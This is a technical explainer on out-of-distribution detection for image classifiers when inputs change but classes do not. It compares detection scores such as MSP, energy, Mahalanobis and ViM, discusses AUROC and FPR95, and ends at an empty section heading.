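# Out-of-distribution detection when the inputs change and the classes do not

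## What out-of-distribution detection assumes

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when a machine-learning model in use receives inputs that differ from its training data. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one class from a fixed list. A classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs labels every image as one or the other, even if the image shows an aeroplane or a screen of static. Its confidence does not reliably drop on such images. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and the network gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%.

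A detector runs alongside the classifier and flags out-of-distribution inputs so that a person or a fallback system can handle them. Researchers have mostly designed detectors for inputs that belong to classes missing from the training set. In practice, many failures involve inputs that have changed while their classes have not. A classifier trained on photos of cats and dogs may still receive cats and dogs, but in images that come from a new camera, are out of focus, or are drawn or generated. Whether a detector built for new classes is useful for these inputs depends on what its designers assumed.

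### Classifier, score and threshold

A modern image classifier works in two stages, which Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) write as one function applied after another in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. First, many layers turn the image into a vector of activations, called the features. A final layer then turns the features into one raw number per class, called the logits. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. If a two-class classifier gives logits of 4 for cat and 1 for dog, the exponentials are about 54.6 and 2.7, so the probability of cat is about 95%. Because exponentials grow quickly, a small increase in one logit can change the probabilities a lot, and Hendrycks and Gimpel blame this for much of the misplaced confidence.

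A detector computes a detection score for each input and compares it with a threshold. It accepts inputs at or above the threshold as in-distribution, meaning that they look like draws from the distribution that produced the training data, and flags the rest. (Some papers flip the sign of the score and reverse the comparison, which is equivalent.) The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability that the classifier gives to its top class. Other scores combine the logits differently or measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training images. Many of these detectors are post-hoc, meaning that they compute the score from an already trained classifier without retraining it, so they are easy to add to a system already in use.

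### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Write X for an input and Y for its label. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of meeting each input together with each label, and it splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

P(X) describes how often each input occurs, and P(Y | X) describes which label goes with it. Let P′ be the distribution of the data the system receives in use.

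In covariate shift, the inputs change while the classes and the labelling rule stay the same, so P′(X) ≠ P(X) and P′(Y | X) = P(Y | X). *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that learned from dogs sitting on grass and then meets a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The right output is still "dog". If the training set holds only photographs, however, a pencil sketch of a dog has probability zero under P(X), and P(Y | X) is strictly undefined there. The labelling rule stays the same only in the sense that a person would call the sketch a dog too. An image can also be so blurred that nobody could name the object, even though the test set keeps the old label.

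In semantic shift, inputs come from classes that are not in the training set. The cat-and-dog classifier has no correct output for a fox, however well it has learned its task. The two kinds of shift can occur separately or together, and *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as independent axes. Its examples are a system that encounters a bicycle but has no category for it, and a system used at night, when the categories are familiar but performance will probably suffer.

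In *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, a paper on detecting changed inputs from partly labelled data, Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026) call a covariate shift near when P′(X) differs only slightly from P(X) and far when it differs a lot. The usual measure is distance between features, but they regard the split as mainly a matter of how hard the shift is to detect. They also give a formula for that difficulty. With equal numbers of original and shifted images, the lowest error rate any detector could reach is ½(1 − d), where d is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. At d = 0.2, even the best possible detector gets 40% of images wrong when it judges images one at a time, whatever score it uses.

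The notation for semantic shift causes more trouble. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in the widely used survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write it as P′(Y) ≠ P(Y), and so do Gabetni and colleagues. Taken literally, this includes changes in how often known classes appear. Suppose a camera in an animal shelter records equal numbers of cats and dogs during training, and then 80 cats for every 20 dogs in kitten season. P(Y) has changed a great deal, but the detector has no image to flag. If a single fox then appears among a thousand animals, the detector should flag it, even though P(Y) has hardly changed. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) distinguishes the two cases by calling a change in class frequencies label shift. Most authors seem to mean that some class has probability zero in training and more than zero in use. Yang and colleagues in effect add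 this condition in words when they require that out-of-distribution samples share no labels with the training data.

Tamang and colleagues instead express semantic shift as a change in P(Y | X). This is less specific than it seems, because it also covers cases where old inputs get new labels. By Bayes' rule, a change in class frequencies also changes P(Y | X) for any image that could be either animal.

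### AUROC and FPR95

Accuracy is a misleading measure of a detector. If one input in a hundred is shifted, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore adopted the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector accepts against the share of shifted inputs that it accepts by mistake, at every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random shifted one. Random scores give 50% on average, and a value below 50% means that the score tends to rank shifted inputs as more typical than in-distribution ones.

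AUROC does not depend on a particular threshold, but a working detector needs one. The second common measure, FPR95, is the share of shifted inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower values are better.

Suppose a detector scores twenty in-distribution images and five shifted ones. One in-distribution image scores 2, one scores 5, and the other eighteen score 8 or more. The shifted images score 1, 3, 4, 6 and 7. Of the 100 pairs of one in-distribution and one shifted image, the image at 2 scores higher in one, the image at 5 in three, and the remaining eighteen in all 90 of theirs. The total is 94 pairs, so the AUROC is 94%. To accept 95% of the in-distribution images, the detector must accept nineteen of them, which puts the threshold at 5. The shifted images at 6 and 7 also pass, so FPR95 is 40%. If the in-distribution image at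 5 scored 7.5 instead, AUROC would rise only to 96%, while FPR95 would fall to zero.

As the example suggests, FPR95 depends on the few in-distribution images with the lowest scores, whereas AUROC averages over all of them. The two metrics can rank the difficulty of two tests differently. A nearest-neighbour method that Gabetni and colleagues ran on ImageNet had a better AUROC on far shifts than on near ones (74.8% against 54.4%) but a worse FPR95 (80.8% against 62.6%).

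Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how rare shifted inputs are. Suppose that 100 inputs out of 10,000 are shifted and that FPR95 is 40%. The detector catches 60 of the 100 shifted inputs. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 ordinary inputs, or 495, so roughly nine in ten alarms are false. Such a detector can still have an AUROC of 94%.

### The three assumptions

The standard formulation comes down to three assumptions:

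1. What the detector must catch is a new class.
2. A clean, correctly labelled in-distribution set exists.
3. The detector's builders can construct it and set its threshold without target data, that is, without examples from the shifted distribution that the system meets in use.

*COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) states the new-class assumption explicitly. It counts any input without semantic shift as in-distribution, including a blurred or stylised image of a known class, because the classifier ought to be able to handle it. On this view, a detector that flags a blurred dog has made a mistake. Researchers dispute this policy, and Yang and colleagues make exceptions to it themselves. They say detection should target inputs to which the model cannot or is not meant to generalise, and they accept that a cautious medical imaging system might reject anything that departs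 from its training distribution.

Engineers use the clean set to train the classifier and, for many scores, to define a typical feature vector. They also set the threshold on a held-out part of it. Wrong labels damage the classifier and, through it, the score; Humblot-Renaux and colleagues test this with a version of the image set CIFAR-100 in which about 40% of the training labels are wrong. Images that do not belong in the set can make the threshold too low. If such images make up 5% of those used to set the threshold, and they have the lowest scores, then a threshold meant to reject the bottom 5% rejects them and almost nothing else. Yang and colleagues assign contaminated data to a separate field, outlier detection, where the majority of the observations defines what is normal.

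The usual argument for doing without target data is that nobody can collect examples of everything that might turn up. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) rejects training on out-of-distribution examples because there can be infinitely many of them. It is easy to set a threshold without them. *CAMEO* (2026), a system for diagnosing skin conditions from photographs, uses a score between 0 and 1 that is high when an image's features lie in the main directions of variation of the training features. The threshold is the 5th percentile of the score on validation images from the training source, which was 0.9426. By construction, at least 95% of those validation images pass, and about 95% of new images from the same source should pass too. The procedure does not predict how many images from another clinic will fall below the threshold. *CAMEO*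 uses this threshold to detect covariate shift, so a builder can drop the assumption about new classes and keep the one about target data.

Building a good score without target data is harder. Li and colleagues trained a network on three classes, aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then tried to detect images of dogs using distance between features. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because telling the three training classes apart did not require features that separate dogs from cats. With larger networks trained on ImageNet, they found that keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the AUROC of the same kind of score by more than 10 points on average. But the useful directions differed between out-of-distribution datasets, and directions chosen for one dataset made detection of others worse.

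Published benchmarks also relax the assumption by supplying some out-of-distribution data for tuning. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how this affects reported results. They fitted detectors once with half of the out-of-distribution dataset they would test on, and once with only the other out-of-distribution datasets. For a linear rule fitted to the features, the average AUROC on ImageNet was 98.9% the first way and 91.7% the second. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 94.5% to 74.7%, below the 80.8% of a simple score with nothing fitted. Most of the apparent gain came from recognising a particular dataset. Lee and Kang found no such inflation when they tuned one constant on a dataset that the benchmark sets aside for the purpose, as much of the field does. The problem applies to richer fits, and it probably carries over to changed inputs, where a detector tuned on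 one kind of blur could as easily have learned little more than how to recognise that blur.

### Where the formulation came from

The closest precursor to out-of-distribution detection is open-set recognition, in which a classifier must correctly classify inputs from known classes and reject inputs from unknown ones. Its benchmarks usually split a single dataset by class. For example, a researcher might train on six of the ten handwritten digits and keep the other four as unknowns. Both groups of digits come from the same paper, pens and scanner, so class is almost the only difference between them.

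Hendrycks and Gimpel coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). They asked whether a test example comes from a different distribution than the training data, without mentioning classes, which is a broader question than the one the field settled on. Some of their experiments paired datasets with different classes. MSP separated the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 from a collection of scenes with an AUROC of 95%, and handwritten digits from typeface characters with an AUROC of 85%. Other experiments changed only the inputs. When they mixed street, train or restaurant noise into recorded speech, the AUROC was between 98% and 100%.

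A second experiment in the same paper somewhat weakens the speech result as evidence that MSP can detect covariate shift. The noise had more than doubled the errors of the first speech recogniser. It raised the error rate of a different network only from 29.7% to 30.4%, and there the AUROC of MSP ranged from 68% to 94% depending on the noise. The comparison suggests that MSP responded largely to the harm the noise did and only indirectly to the noise itself, although the two networks also differed in other ways.

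Later work concentrated on new classes, probably in large part because they were convenient to test. According to *A Unified Survey*, earlier research on anomaly detection for deep classifiers had often relied on proprietary or low-quality data, and reusing existing datasets made evaluation much easier. A researcher can take CIFAR-10 as the known data and photographs of house numbers as the unknown data, check that their classes do not overlap, and label each image by the dataset it came from, without any manual annotation. Under covariate shift, the source dataset is not enough to determine the right answer, because whether a detector should accept a blurred photo of a dog depends on what the system is for.

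Comparing two datasets is convenient, but they differ in much more than their classes. Resolution, framing and colour all differ too, so a detector that responded only to resolution could get an excellent AUROC without being sensitive to new classes. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets known as far out-of-distribution have a large covariate shift as well as a semantic one. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* objects that such benchmarks do not specify which type of shift they are meant to capture.

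Related literature has a name for the case where the inputs change but the classes do not. Yang and colleagues call it sensory anomaly detection, and its typical uses include factory inspection and forgery detection. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) keeps that classification. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, associating covariate shift with anomaly detection and semantic shift with out-of-distribution detection proper.

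### The image sets

Most tests of changed inputs start from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and alter the images while keeping the class names.

- ImageNet-1K is the reference set, with 1,000 classes; *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) counts 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 for testing.
- ImageNet-V2 holds 10,000 new photographs, which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, gathered by repeating the original collection procedure as closely as they could.
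- ImageNet-C contains the original test photographs after algorithmic damage: Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five severities each.
- ImageNet-R consists of 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, which *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) introduced. The original annotators had instructions to collect photographs only, as *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) points out, so the styles are new and the classes are not.
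- ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 classes with about 50 sketches each, according to *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026).
- GenImage, in the description of Gabetni and colleagues, consists of ImageNet classes that various generative models have produced afresh.

ImageNet-R includes line drawings, and *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) describes ImageNet-Sketch as semantically a subset of ImageNet-R, so results on the two are not independent evidence. ImageNet-R also covers only 200 classes, so comparing it with the full ImageNet test set changes the class frequencies as well as the style.

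Gabetni and colleagues class ImageNet-V2 and GenImage as near shifts and ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C as far shifts, although ImageNet-C at its lowest severity includes some fairly mild brightness changes. Near shifts can still reduce accuracy. Recht and colleagues found that classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet-V2, and they attributed the loss to images that were only slightly harder than the originals.

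## How the scores are computed, and how they respond to a changed input

Blurring a photograph of a dog or taking it with a new camera changes the pixels, which changes the features and, in turn, the logits. The detector computes its score from the features, the logits, or both. The same blur can lower one score and raise another, depending on which quantities each formula uses.

### Scores computed from the logits

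Let zₖ be the logit of class k, for K classes in all, and let log be the natural logarithm. Three common scores use only the logits:

- MSP = the largest value of exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)
- maximum logit = the largest zₖ
- energy score = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), Liu, Owens and colleagues proposed the energy score as a direct replacement for MSP. Their formula also has a temperature T, which divides the logits inside the exponentials and multiplies the logarithm. They set T = 1 because raising it made in-distribution and new-class images harder to tell apart. The formulas above also use T = 1.

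The three scores are closely related. The class with the largest logit also has the largest probability, so if m is the maximum logit, then MSP = exp(m) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log MSP = m − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) = maximum logit − energy score.

MSP is at least 1/K, so the energy score exceeds the maximum logit by at most log K, which is about 6.9 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The two are nearly equal for confident predictions, differing by about 0.01 at an MSP of 0.99. MSP depends only on this difference, so adding the same constant to every logit does not change it.

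Liu and colleagues argue that this loses useful information, because both the maximum logit and the energy score tend to be higher for in-distribution images. In their example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gives an MSP of 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for an image of a house number, while the energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11.

Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also object that softmax discards the absolute size of the logits. Their score, LogitGap, is the average difference between the largest logit and each of the others. It depends on the gaps between logits but not on their overall level. In practice they average over only the top few logits, because the logits of very unlikely classes are mostly noise.

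### The density argument for the energy score

The case for the energy score rests partly on theory. If a detector knew the density p(x) of the training distribution, meaning how likely an input like x is, it could flag inputs with low density. An ordinary classifier estimates only the probability of each label given the input. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, showed how to read a density off its logits anyway. They define the joint density of an input x and class k as

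p(x, k) = exp(zₖ) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the total equal 1. Summing over the classes gives p(x) = Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) / Z, and dividing the joint density by this sum gives back the usual softmax probabilities. In logarithms,

log p(x) = energy score − log Z.

Z is the same for every input, so the energy score ranks images in the same order as this density does. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Liu and colleagues use this equation to justify the energy score and note that a detector never needs to compute Z. Later work adopted this result. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022), for example, calls the energy score provably aligned with the density of the inputs.

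The algebra is correct, but p(x) in it is simply whatever density the logits happen to define. It matches the distribution of the training photographs only if training makes it match. Ordinary classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Now add the same number c to every logit of one input. The probability of class k becomes

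exp(zₖ + c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + c) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

because the factor exp(c) cancels. The prediction and the loss stay exactly the same, while the energy score rises by c. As *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) points out, c can be a different number for each input.

Adding the same constant to all of an input's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged but can reverse its ranking by energy score. Suppose a classifier gives a typical photo the logits (6, 1, 0) and a strange one (4, 1, 0), so their energy scores are 6.01 and 4.07. A second classifier gives the typical photo the same logits but gives the strange one (7, 4, 3), so the strange photo now has the higher energy score, 7.07. The two classifiers have identical probabilities and identical cross-entropy losses on both photos, so cross-entropy does not favor either classifier.

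Yang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs*, study networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. A common detector for these networks averages each node's energy score with those of its neighbours, so one extreme score can distort the scores around it. To address this, they add penalties to the training loss that keep the size and the sum of the logits similar from node to node.

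Another way to see the gap is to average log pₖ = zₖ − energy score over all classes, where pₖ is the softmax probability of class k. Rearranged, this gives

energy score = average logit − average log pₖ.

For the logits (6, 1, 0), the average logit is 2.33 and the other part is 3.68, which add up to 6.01. The cross-entropy loss does not constrain the average logit. The other part depends only on the class probabilities, which describe which label an input is likely to have, not how common the input is.

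In practice the average logit probably varies less than the algebra allows. The cross-entropy gradients for the final layer's class weights add up to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of those weights. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, shrinks that sum, so the average logit ends up near zero for every input. The energy score is then just a function of the class probabilities, which still does not make it a density.

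In the revised version of the energy paper, Liu and colleagues drop the density equation from their main argument, although they still describe the score as aligned with density. They argue that training raises the energy scores of in-distribution data because it raises the logit of the correct class. This is largely right for the training images. A small gradient step on the logits changes the energy score in proportion to q − Σₖ pₖ², where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k and q is that of the correct class. The change is positive whenever q is between one half and 1, but it can be negative when the classifier is wrong. More importantly, the loss has no term for images outside the training set, so it does not determine whether their energy scores end up higher or lower.

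Grathwohl and colleagues train log p(x) with a separate term, in addition to the classification loss, which requires drawing artificial images from the model throughout training. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), one reviewer noted that this log p(x) differs from an energy score only by a constant, yet it separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.67, against 0.91 for the energy score of an ordinary classifier. If the energy score worked because it tracked density, a network trained to model density should have done at least as well. The networks differed in other ways too, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

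Yixuan Li, a co-author of the energy paper, has since accepted the objection. In *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, Burapacheep and Li (2024) write that the energy score of an ordinary classifier is unconstrained and need not reflect the log-likelihood. They instead train networks whose feature vectors all have length 1, and model each class as a cluster around one direction. Under this model, if the classes are equally common, a version of the energy score equals the log density of the features plus a constant. How well this holds in practice depends on how closely real features form clusters of the assumed shape.

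### A worked example

The numbers in this table are illustrative. They describe a classifier with three classes and images whose true class is class 1.

| Image | Logits | Prediction | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score | LogitGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp photo | (6, 1, 0) | class 1, correct | 0.991 | 6 | 6.01 | 5.5 |
| Blur halves the logits | (3, 0.5, 0) | class 1, correct | 0.883 | 3 | 3.12 | 2.75 |
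| Change lowers every logit by 3 | (3, −2, −3) | class 1, correct | 0.991 | 3 | 3.01 | 5.5 |
| Change swaps the top two logits | (1, 6, 0) | class 2, wrong | 0.991 | 6 | 6.01 | 5.5 |

Suppose the thresholds, set on clean validation images, are 0.90 for MSP and 4 for the energy score. The blurred photo scores below both, so both detectors flag an image that the classifier got right. MSP falls by about 11%, and the energy score falls by almost half. How well a score detects blur depends on how far it drops relative to its spread on ordinary images, so the larger percentage drop does not make the energy score the better detector.

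When every logit drops by 3, the class probabilities do not change, so the classifier is as accurate and as confident as before. MSP and LogitGap also stay the same, but the maximum logit and the energy score fall, which makes the image look more out-of-distribution by those two scores.

In the last row, the change has made the classifier wrong, but every score is the same as for the sharp photo. No threshold can separate the two cases, because swapping two logits doesn't change the result of any of the four formulas. Real mistakes often come with smaller gaps between the logits, so these scores catch some of them, but they miss confident mistakes.

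### Length and direction of the features

To see why a blur might halve the logits, it helps to go back one layer. If h is the feature vector, wₖ the weight vector of class k and bₖ a constant, then

zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ = ‖wₖ‖ ‖h‖ cos θₖ + bₖ,

where ‖h‖ is the length of the feature vector and θₖ is the angle between h and wₖ. Ignoring the constants, halving the length of h without turning it halves every logit. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so the prediction does too, while MSP, the maximum logit and the energy score of a confidently classified image all fall.

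*Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) notes that cross-entropy training tends to make feature vectors longer, because once the correct class has the largest logit, multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 lowers the loss. The longest vectors tend to come from images that strongly activate the patterns the network has learned. The same paper cites reports that unfamiliar images often have shorter feature vectors, and that in face recognition the length varies with image quality. Blur, fog or low contrast would plausibly shorten the vectors too, by weakening the activations.

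*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) finds that the pattern does not hold in general, and attributes the earlier observations mostly to simple networks trained for a very long time. It does find that images of a single flat colour often produce short features, because they contain little variation to activate the network. Blur also removes variation, but the paper does not measure its effect. Other changes could make the features longer. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) gives the example of a perfect picture of a cat that a density estimate could flag only because its feature vector is unusually long.

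A changed input can also change the direction of the feature vector, and most such changes need not affect the logits. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) uses a network with 512 features and 10 classes. The ten weight vectors span at most ten dimensions, so the features can move in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. A new camera could shift every image's features a long way in one of these directions without changing MSP, the maximum logit, the energy score or LogitGap. A detector has to measure the features directly to detect such a shift.

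### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class, in units of the spread found in training. Müller and Hein lay out the calculation:

1. Average the features of the training images in each class k to get a class mean μₖ.
2. Subtract from each training feature vector the mean of its class, and compute one covariance matrix C from all the differences. C records how much the features vary in each direction, and all classes share it.
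3. For a new image with features h, compute (h − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μₖ) for each class. The score is minus the smallest of these values.

The inverse matrix C⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the training features vary little. Suppose the features have a variance of 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another. Moving an image 2 units from its class mean adds 2²/4 = 1 to the distance in the first direction and 2²/0.25 = 16 in the second. A new camera that gives every image a slight tint could therefore lower the score sharply if the training photos hardly varied in tint, even when the logits stay the same.

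A change that shortens the features can have the opposite effect. The method assumes that the features of each class are normally distributed and form a cloud of the same shape. Müller and Hein found that in several strong ImageNet networks, feature lengths vary far more between and within classes than this assumption allows. On one such network, images with short features consistently received high scores, whether or not they belonged to a known class. Artificially shortening the features of new-class images made them harder to detect, and lengthening the features made them easier to detect.

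The shared covariance matrix helps to explain this. With a single feature and two equally common classes, whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the pooled variance is (1 + 25)/2 = 13. An odd image 4 units from the mean of the narrower class has a squared distance of 16 under that class's own variance, but only 16/13, or about 1.2, under the pooled variance. Classes with long features also tend to vary more in absolute terms, so the pooled variance is too large for images with short features and makes their distances too small.

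Müller and Hein tested this with 17 kinds of simple artificial images, including plain colours and noise. A detector failed a test if it accepted at least 10% of the images of that kind at the usual 95% threshold. The Mahalanobis score failed 5, 10 and 14 of the 17 tests on three networks. So a blur that shortens the features could lower a photo's energy score and raise its Mahalanobis score.

The remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distance. With this change, the score passed all 17 tests on all three networks, and new-class detection improved on 41 of the 44 networks tested. The score also no longer responds to input changes that only shorten the feature vector, so a blur can be detected only if it changes the vector's direction.

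The relative Mahalanobis score is a variant that subtracts the distance to a single normal distribution fitted to all the training features together. In a direction where the class means do not differ, and which is uncorrelated with the others, both distances grow by the same amount, so the increases cancel. The variant should therefore respond less than the original to the kind of tint described above, which helps with detecting new classes but makes the new camera harder to detect.

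### Nearest neighbours

The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. The detector stores the feature vectors of the training images, each divided by its length. It divides a new image's feature vector by its length too, and the score is minus the distance from that vector to the k-th closest stored vector, where the user chooses k.

The distance between two vectors of length 1 is √(2 − 2 cos θ), where θ is the angle between them. An image whose features point 30 degrees away from the stored vector is at a distance of about 0.52, however long its features were before normalisation. As with normalised Mahalanobis distance, a change that only shortens the features does not affect the score. A change in their direction can lower the score even when the predicted class and its probability stay the same.

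A blurred photo's score also depends on which photos are stored. If the training set contains enough blurred photos of dogs, a new one has close neighbours and the detector accepts it. A Mahalanobis detector uses the same training images only through the class means and the covariance, so a small group of blurred photos has less influence on its score. Searching the stored training set also takes time. Burapacheep and Li measured about 336 microseconds per image for a search through 1.2 million ImageNet features, not counting the time to compute the features.

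### ViM

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines the logits with the part of the features that is unusual for the training set. The detector first finds the main directions of variation of the training features. For a new image, it splits the feature vector into a part within those directions and a remainder, called the residual. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the score as

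ViM score = energy score − α × length of the residual,

where α is a constant fitted to the training data. The name comes from treating v = α × length of the residual as the logit of one extra class. The softmax probability of that class is exp(v) / (exp(v) + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)), which rises exactly when the ViM score falls. (The *CAMEO* score for skin images rests on a related idea.)

Suppose the sharp photo from the table, with an energy score of 6.01, has a scaled residual v of 2, so its ViM score is 6.01 − 2 = 4.01. A new camera might raise v to 5 without changing the logits, which would lower the ViM score to 1.01 but leave the energy score at 6.01. If a blur instead halves the feature vector, the energy score drops to 3.12 and the residual roughly halves to 1. The ViM score is then about 2.12, because the smaller residual offsets part of the drop in the energy score.

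### Editing the activations: ReAct, ASH and RAS

Another group of methods edits the entries of the feature vector, called activations, before computing the logits and then, usually, the energy score from those logits.

ReAct replaces every activation above a cap with the cap, which is a percentile of the activations on training images. With a cap of 3, the activations (1, 2, 9) become (1, 2, 3). ReAct does this because out-of-distribution images often produce a few abnormally high activations, which inflate the logits. If a noisy camera has the same effect on photos of known classes, ReAct removes the increase and makes these photos easier to flag. A blur that weakens all activations leaves most of them below the cap, so ReAct has little effect.

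ASH sets all activations below a chosen percentile of the same image's activations to zero. The variant ASH-S then multiplies the remaining activations by exp(r), where r is the sum of all the original activations divided by the sum of those that remain. A related method, SCALE, applies the same multiplier to the whole vector without setting anything to zero.

For the activations (4, 3, 2, 1), with the top two kept, r = 10/7 and the multiplier is about 4.2. If a blur halves all four activations, r does not change, so the edited features are halved too. If a change flattens the activations to (3, 3, 2, 2), r rises to 10/6 and the multiplier to about 5.3, which offsets some of the weakening. If it concentrates them to (6, 2, 1, 1), r falls to 10/8 and the multiplier to about 3.5. The response therefore depends on the pattern of the activations as well as their size.

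According to the theory behind SCALE, scaling helps when the activations of in-distribution images have a higher mean relative to their standard deviation than those of out-of-distribution images. Guglielmo and Masana checked this on four standard new-class benchmarks, and it failed on three. They also found a more basic problem. Many modern networks, including most vision transformers, allow negative activations in the layer that these methods edit, which can make r small or even negative. With the activations (4, 3, −2, −4), r is 1/7 and the multiplier is about 1.15. Lowering the two negative values by 1 each makes r equal to −1/7, and the multiplier becomes 0.87. A slight change in the input can thus make the method shrink activations instead of amplifying them. On one vision transformer, ASH-S ranked new-class images well above familiar ones.

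Guglielmo and Masana instead propose RAS, a method that keeps only the order of the activations. It sorts the activations of each training image by size and averages the sorted lists into a reference list. For a new image, it replaces the largest activation with the largest reference value, the second largest with the second, and so on. A changed image therefore gets a different score only if its activations change rank. A blur that only halved all the activations would leave the score the same as for the sharp photo.

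### Which layer to read

Each of these methods usually takes its features from the last layer before the logits, which may contain little information about a change of camera or style. Classification training doesn't penalize the network for discarding the difference between a sharp dog and a blurred one, since both have the same label. Late in training, the features of each class tend to contract towards the class mean, a process called neural collapse. Adding blurred copies of the training images, a common way to make a classifier more robust, trains the network more directly to map sharp and blurred dogs to similar features. If the features became identical, no score computed from them could separate the two.

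Earlier layers keep more texture and colour. According to Müller and Hein, the original Mahalanobis detector used both low-level and high-level features, but later users used only the last layer. Ray's detector combines the two again. It joins 128 features from an early stage of the network, meant to capture texture and changes of domain, with 512 from the final stage, meant to capture the content of the image. It then divides the features by their length and computes the Mahalanobis distance.

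Ray also tested a training penalty that pulls each image's features towards the mean of its class. Classification accuracy improved, but the detector's average AUROC fell from 94.8% to 93.7%. The difference is small, and none of the test sets isolates covariate shift. The set he labels a domain shift contains house numbers, which are new classes for a network trained on CIFAR-10, and he used some of these images to train part of the detector. The result fits the idea that grouping features more tightly by class leaves less information for detection, but it does not show how much information about blur or style the early features add.

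A builder can also choose the layer by experiment. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* uses the size of the activations in one block of layers as the score. The method creates artificial out-of-distribution images from the training images, then picks the block with the largest ratio of activation size on the real images to activation size on the artificial ones. This requires no real out-of-distribution data, but the choice depends on how the builder makes the artificial images. For example, a block that responds strongly to scrambled photos may not respond to a change of drawing style.

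Computing the score from an earlier layer also changes which inputs the detector is likely to flag. It may make a blurred image of a dog easier to tell from a sharp one, but the same sensitivity causes more false alarms if the detector is meant to find only new classes.

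## Which shifted inputs a detector should flag

When a detector flags a blurred photo of a dog, it may be doing its job or raising a false alarm. Researchers have defended three goals that give different answers:

1. New-class detection: flag only inputs from unseen classes, and accept every shifted input from a known class. Full-spectrum evaluation tests for this.
2. Shift detection: flag any input from a changed distribution, whatever its class.
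3. Failure detection: flag the inputs that this particular classifier gets wrong, whatever the cause.

The table applies each goal to a classifier that learned to tell cats from dogs using sharp photographs.

| Input | Classifier's answer | New-class detection | Shift detection | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photo of a dog | dog | accept | accept | accept |
| Ordinary photo of a dog | cat | accept | accept | flag |
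| Sketch of a dog | dog | accept | flag | accept |
| Blurred photo of a dog | cat | accept | flag | flag |
| Photo of a dog, blurred beyond recognition | dog, by luck | accept | flag | accept |
| Photo of a fox, a new species | dog | flag | flag | flag |

The goals require the same decision only in the first and last rows. A score that separates sketches from photos with an AUROC of 90% is a good shift detector but a poor new-class detector, because it will flag many sketches of dogs that it should accept.

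### Accepting every input from a known class

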